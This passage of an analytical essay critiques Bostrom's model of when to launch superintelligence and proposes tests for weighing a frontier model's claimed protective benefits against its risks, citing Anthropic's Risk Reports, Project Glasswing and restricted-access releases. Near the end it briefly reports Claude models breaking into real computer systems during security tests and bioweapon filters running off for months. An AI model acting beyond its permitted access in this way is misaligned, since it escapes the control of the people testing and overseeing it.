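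Even a little concern for future generations changes the model's result. One reader reran it assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and people could still expect to live for about another 1,000 years.

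Even a strictly person-affecting view needn't be as narrow as the paper's. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people alive now want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom considers the wishes of families and thinks they roughly cancel out, because someone old might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while someone young might want an earlier one to save a grandparent. But he doesn't consider the wish for the world not to end, which he left for the analysis he hasn't written.

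### Are expected years the right measure?

The simple model treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Few people would agree to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so Bostrom also tries valuing each extra year less than the one before. With the moderate rate of decline he takes from health economics, the simple model's 97% limit falls only to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so long.

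Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more, though he accepts that it would justify waiting significantly longer. He argues that old age is unattractive mostly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could relieve. He also cites a study suggesting that most hospital patients aged 80 and over still value living longer. More than two thirds of those studied would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

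Averages have a more serious problem. In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader noticed that the simple model therefore can't distinguish a 97% chance of killing everybody from the certainty of killing 97% of people, chosen at random, and letting the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, but the first is worse in one way, because it would probably leave nobody, while the survivors of the second could have children and rebuild.

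Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only when life expectancy goes up, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. He added that killing some people for certain leaves people with very unequal fates, which some would see as an extra injustice.

These are fair points about the 97% figure, but the timing model has the same problem at lower risks. With 10% yearly progress, launching is optimal under the model at a 19% risk of killing everyone. It would also be optimal if the launch were certain to kill 19% of the population, or about 1.5 billion people. The model measures each person's life expectancy, which is the same in both cases, and doesn't account for whether anyone would survive.

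It also treats death as the worst outcome. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of failure tolerable. But another reader objected that whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some failures are worse than death, the tolerable risk is lower.

### Who agreed to the operation?

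A surgeon explains the risks and lets the patient decide. Building superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, and most people haven't agreed to it. Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but the driver at least asked. Häggström argues that AI companies are risking eight billion lives while asking almost nobody for permission.

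Häggström admits that the medical idea of informed consent is hard to apply to large projects, because hardly any could go ahead if every person had a veto, but without one some people will bear risks they never accepted. He concludes that AI companies need democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later response to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

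People disagree widely about how much risk would be tolerable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

When readers raised the lack of consent, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. He thinks we can work out what would be good for people without settling who should choose for them. He also expects the actual decision process to be neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to try to influence it.

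That answers the objection that the paper takes the decision away from the patient, but the paper's own results make consent more important, because people's interests differ and no single patient's interests could settle the question. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people. By the formula above, with 10% yearly progress, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch once the risk falls to about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that a successful launch would bring, so by the same formula they have no reason to launch yet if there is any risk at all.

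A ban on superintelligence would also affect people who never agreed to it, including some whose lives the technology might have saved. Häggström's demand for a majority seems reasonable mainly because most people would still be alive to change their minds after a delay, but not after a failed launch.

### Crashes happen one at a time

Waymo and Bostrom both ask people to accept some deaths to prevent more. In Waymo's case, the deaths on both sides are of the same kind, crashes with either a computer or a human driving. Bostrom weighs separate deaths from disease and ageing, most of them late in life, against a chance that everybody dies together, including newborns.

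If only deaths are counted, a 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 82 million, about as many as die from ordinary causes in 16 months. If superintelligence would have prevented all ordinary deaths, delaying its launch by a year saves lives on average only if the delay lowers the chance that it kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

The expected number of deaths is a useful guide for robotaxis because the actual toll comes close to it once a fleet has driven enough miles. If launching a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the expected toll is 820 million people, but in Bostrom's model it kills either nobody or everyone.

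## When should a claimed protective benefit count in favour of releasing a model?

AI companies decide every few months whether to release another frontier model, and some now weigh the model's benefits to the world against its risks. A company that says its model will protect people from hackers or epidemics may use that claim to justify a release that would otherwise look too dangerous.

### How companies weigh benefits now

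Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, aims for its models to do the world as a whole more good than harm. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the catastrophic risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has also promised to admit when a model poses a significant danger in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from rivals' models. Williams and Freund noted early in 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

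In its 2025 framework, Meta considers benefits only for models below the threshold it calls critical. This limit is sensible because it stops a company from justifying a catastrophic risk with many small conveniences.

When Anthropic (2026) introduced Risk Reports, it said that they would "quantify risk", but it hasn't quantified the protective benefits of its work. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged that the risks from its models were low and that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It described the benefits in words: safety techniques that other developers can copy, advice to governments, discounts for nonprofits, and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in 28 days. It didn't estimate how much any of this lowered the chance of a pandemic, a cyberattack or a war.

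Most of these are benefits of Anthropic being a leading AI company, rather than of releasing a particular model. Anthropic argues that the two go together, because working with widely used models gives it credibility with governments. That may be true, but the argument would support almost any release that kept Anthropic among the leading companies. Anthropic also admitted that its progress might speed up less careful developers, and that it couldn't tell whether this was good or bad overall.

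By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for dangerous misbehaviour by its models from "very low" to "low", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It was also acting as though its models could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. It still concluded that the models passed the cost-benefit test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the benefits that Anthropic listed this time, including its cyberdefence project, its support for state safety laws and its refusal to allow certain military uses. In his account, none of them comes with a figure for how much risk it removes.

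Anthropic did offer figures for one danger, a well-resourced group making a biological weapon much worse than Covid. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that such a group tries at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. For about ten such groups, this gives a chance of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range of Anthropic's overall estimates. The range is very wide, and Mowshowitz thinks even the top of it is too low. But because the estimate is broken into steps, he can say which one he disagrees with, which he couldn't do with a list of benefits.

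### Four tests

A company that wants credit for protection could set out its claim in the same way. Let R be the yearly chance of some catastrophe without the model. The reduction in risk that the company can claim for a release is then roughly:

credit = R × m × u × a × d

Here m is the share of the risk that the protection would remove if everyone who needed it had it, and u is the share of those people who actually use it. The term a is the share of the protection that would be lost without this release, and d is the share that survives once attackers adapt.

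One test of a claimed protective benefit is whether it has a working mechanism. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to write its situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. For this to protect anyone, officials have to read the report sooner, act sooner, and so prevent infections. Only the time saved on writing is quantified. If officials meet once a day, a report that arrives at noon instead of six in the evening may change nothing. If a medical team is waiting for the report, the team could leave a day earlier, and in an outbreak that doubles every two weeks it would find about 5% fewer cases on arrival. The mechanism is therefore plausible, and its effect would be modest but measurable.

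One test is whether the protection is in use or only possible. In the same document, Anthropic says that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. This shows that people are using the model, but a hospital is protected only when a fix is running on its computers. If the 12% repair rate on Anthropic's public ledger held for all 33,000 flaws, about 4,000 would have a fix, though companies that pay for repairs probably fix a larger share. The relevant figure is how many machines have the fix installed.

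A possible benefit is worth its size multiplied by its probability. But a company that counts possible benefits, such as a vaccine its model might help design next year, should also count possible harms over the same period, such as a virus the model might help design.

A claimed protective benefit should count in favour of releasing a model only if the protection would be lost without that release. Anthropic began Project Glasswing without releasing its model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the model was so good at breaking into computers that Anthropic wanted defenders to get ahead before other developers had equally capable models. The partners included Amazon, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in free use of the model, according to Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity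 Breakthrough Invite-Only*. Any attacks that Glasswing has prevented are a benefit of restricted access, so they can't count in favour of a general release.

A new model adds little protection if rivals' models are just as good at defence. A company that cites rivals' models to argue that its own adds less danger must also take them into account when it estimates the benefits.

A claimed protective benefit should count for more if it outlasts the attackers' response. Glasswing gave defenders a temporary head start. Attackers were already using AI before it began. Anthropic says that in late 2025 it disrupted the first reported spying campaign run largely by AI. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page also includes a research article about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities. The repairs will last, but at the ledger's average pace so far, about 90 fixes a month,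 maintainers would need roughly four more years to fix the flaws Anthropic has already reported. Attackers will probably have a comparable model before then.

A large claimed benefit can shrink quickly when it is multiplied by several shares. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1%, and full use of a model's protection would remove a fifth of that risk, or 0.2 percentage points. If half the people who need the protection use it, a tenth of their protection depends on this release, and half of that survives the attackers' response, the release lowers the risk by only 0.005 points. If the release also adds more than 0.005 points of risk, it makes the world more dangerous. If nobody could get the protection any other way, the reduction would be ten times larger, or 0.05 points.

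### Can people have the protection without the release?

A robotaxi has to be on the road to prevent crashes, but people can often get much of the protection an AI model offers while taking only part of the risk.

A cost-benefit test should therefore compare general release with restricted access as well as with no release. Suppose that giving a model to everyone would prevent 100 units of harm and cause 60, while giving it only to approved defenders would prevent 80 and cause 10. General release would prevent a net 40 units of harm, but restricted access would prevent a net 70. Going from restricted access to general release would prevent another 20 units but cause another 50, so the company should stop at restricted access unless the wider release has other large benefits.

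Anthropic attempted this kind of separation on 9 November 2026, when it released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had already divided the previous version this way, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in the public form. If a security company fixes a thousand flaws with Mythos, that is a reason to give security companies access to Mythos. The case for selling Fable to everyone must be based on what Fable does with its safeguards on, which is mostly ordinary useful work.

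A company can also share a model's results without releasing the model. Anthropic has launched a service that searches open-source software for flaws when the maintainers ask for it. The service gives them a list of problems to fix without giving anyone outside the company a tool for finding more. Or a company can use a model only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses an unreleased model heavily for coding and for generating data. An internal model could do a lot of defensive research, but keeping it inside the company doesn't reduce the risk that it acts against the company's wishes.

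Access restrictions can also fail. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on some of its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz says that roughly 50,000 people were involved, and that a few contractors separately gained unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. The filter failure went unnoticed for eleven months, though Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had misused the unfiltered models. Still, a company that claims credit for restricting access should use a realistic failure rate when it estimates the remaining risk.

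Protective uses are harder to separate from harmful ones in biology than in software, because much of the knowledge that helps a vaccine designer also helps a weapon designer. In February, Anthropic said that blocking every use that might help someone design a new kind of weapon could seriously hold back medical research. It wasn't sure that any way of making this risk very low would be worth the drawbacks. Approving particular laboratories avoids some of this dilemma, because checking that a vaccine laboratory is real is much easier than working out what an anonymous user intends to do with an answer.

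### Building the defences first

Some protection requires no new model, and under Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, it would come first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related case for "defensive acceleration" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software, rather than speed up or slow down all technology.

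Air filters in schools and offices would work against both natural and engineered viruses, and an attacker can't easily design a virus to get around them. Suppose a model raises the yearly risk of an epidemic to 1%, and good filters and vaccines would bring that down to 0.3%. Releasing the model four years before those defences are ready adds about 2.8 percentage points of risk over that period. Releasing it after they are ready avoids that added risk, and people still get the model.

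Defences are often slow and dull to build, and they may go unfunded until the danger is obvious. A company might then be right that waiting for a defence such as better ventilation means waiting indefinitely. That is a stronger reason to set a deadline or pay for the defences than to release the model without them.

There is also a good argument that broad access spreads defence faster. Far more people want to protect computers than to attack them, and defenders know their own systems best. If a million organisations needed a model for defence and a company could vet 2,000 a month, vetting them all would take more than 40 years. Glasswing's first partners were mostly very large companies, while a small hospital or a volunteer programmer may need the help more. Buterin wants defences that don't depend on trusting a central authority, so he would have reason to dislike one company deciding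 who gets protection.

Whether broad access helps depends on what is holding defenders back. If they can't find the flaws in their software, giving them all a good model could help a lot, especially where updates install automatically. At present, though, defenders mostly lack people who can check and install repairs, so a general release would reveal more flaws to both sides than defenders can fix. Broad access also makes more sense once attackers have equally good tools, because withholding the model from defenders no longer protects anyone.

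### Learning from mistakes

Companies sometimes defend early release by saying they learn things from real use that they can't learn from tests. Waymo's history supports this. The company expanded city by city, and it changed its software after finding that its cars had driven past stopped school buses. If a flaw causes a few dozen incidents in one city, the harm is small compared with the benefit of fixing it before the cars reach ten more.

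An AI company can also release a model to a small share of users first, but this only reveals common problems. A fault that would appear 10,000 times a month in full use would appear about 100 times in a one-month trial with 1% of the users. If full use would cause a catastrophe once every ten years, there would be about a 1 in 12,000 chance of it happening during the same trial. A trial without incidents is therefore good evidence that bad advice and rude answers are rare, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk of a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

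Small AI incidents are sometimes warnings of larger dangers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, because a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The British government's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misbehaving models, partly because of disclosures about such tests.

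The incidents behind these lessons did little damage, and investigators could trace it. But they nearly went unnoticed, whereas the operator of a self-driving fleet usually hears about a crash the same day. Mowshowitz points out that the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic discovered this only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Other dangers may give no warning of this kind. If someone used a model to help start an epidemic, the first sign might be sick people in a hospital, and investigators might never learn which tools the attacker had used. Withdrawing the model wouldn't stop the epidemic, and a company that had published the model's weights couldn't withdraw it at all. For these dangers, a company has to rely on what it learns before release from laboratory trials and attempts to break its safeguards.

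### Who has to prove it?

The company that estimates a model's benefits is usually the company that will sell it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's policy normally leaves the final decision on a model to the chief executive and the official who oversees the policy. Mowshowitz writes that the company "cannot be objective" about the conclusion that its work passes a cost-benefit test. He also praises it for disclosing so many embarrassing mistakes in the same document, so the worry is less about lying than about how anyone judges a close call with so much money at stake.

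Outside checks are still limited. Anthropic's policy requires an independent review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. Its oversight trust can ask for a review at other times, but hadn't done so for the August report. METR did examine one section, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to block or redact that review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. Williams and Freund suggest that if few organisations are able to do this work, Anthropic could help create more by committing to use them.

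US tobacco law is a better example to follow, because it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to sell a new e-cigarette rather than on the FDA. A company that offers protection as a reason to accept a catastrophic risk should bear the same burden, because it has the data and makes the money. A company whose model adds very little risk doesn't need this argument and can sell the model because people find it useful.

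Some companies already put the burden of proof on themselves when a model might be dangerous. Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

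Dario Amodei, who announced the delay, also called for governments or licensed outsiders to test models, and for a ban on deploying models that pass certain danger thresholds unless they have better safeguards. The same testers could check claimed protective benefits. They could ask Anthropic's partners how many repairs they have installed, or compare outbreaks where officials did and didn't use a model.

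Demanding proof also does harm, because some of the claims will be true. People whom a delayed model would have saved don't know it, so they don't complain, and a regulator who blocks a good model gets much less blame than one who approves a dangerous one. This can make regulators too cautious, as critics of slow drug approval have long argued.

How sure a company should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that waiting would reveal whether a claim of protection is true. Let B be the harm that people suffer during the wait if it is true, and L the harm that an immediate release causes if it is false. Releasing now is better only if the probability that the claim is true exceeds:

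L / (L + B)

Suppose a model would prevent 12,000 deaths a year if the claim is true, and releasing it would cause 14,000 deaths if the claim is false. If the claim is true, about 1,400 people the model would have saved would die during a six-week wait to check it, so the company should be about 91% sure of the claim before it skips the wait. If checking the claim would take a year, 12,000 such deaths could occur, and being 54% sure would be enough. If restricted access already let approved defenders provide four fifths of the protection during the six-week wait, only about 280 such deaths would occur, and the company should be 98% sure before it releases the model to everyone else.
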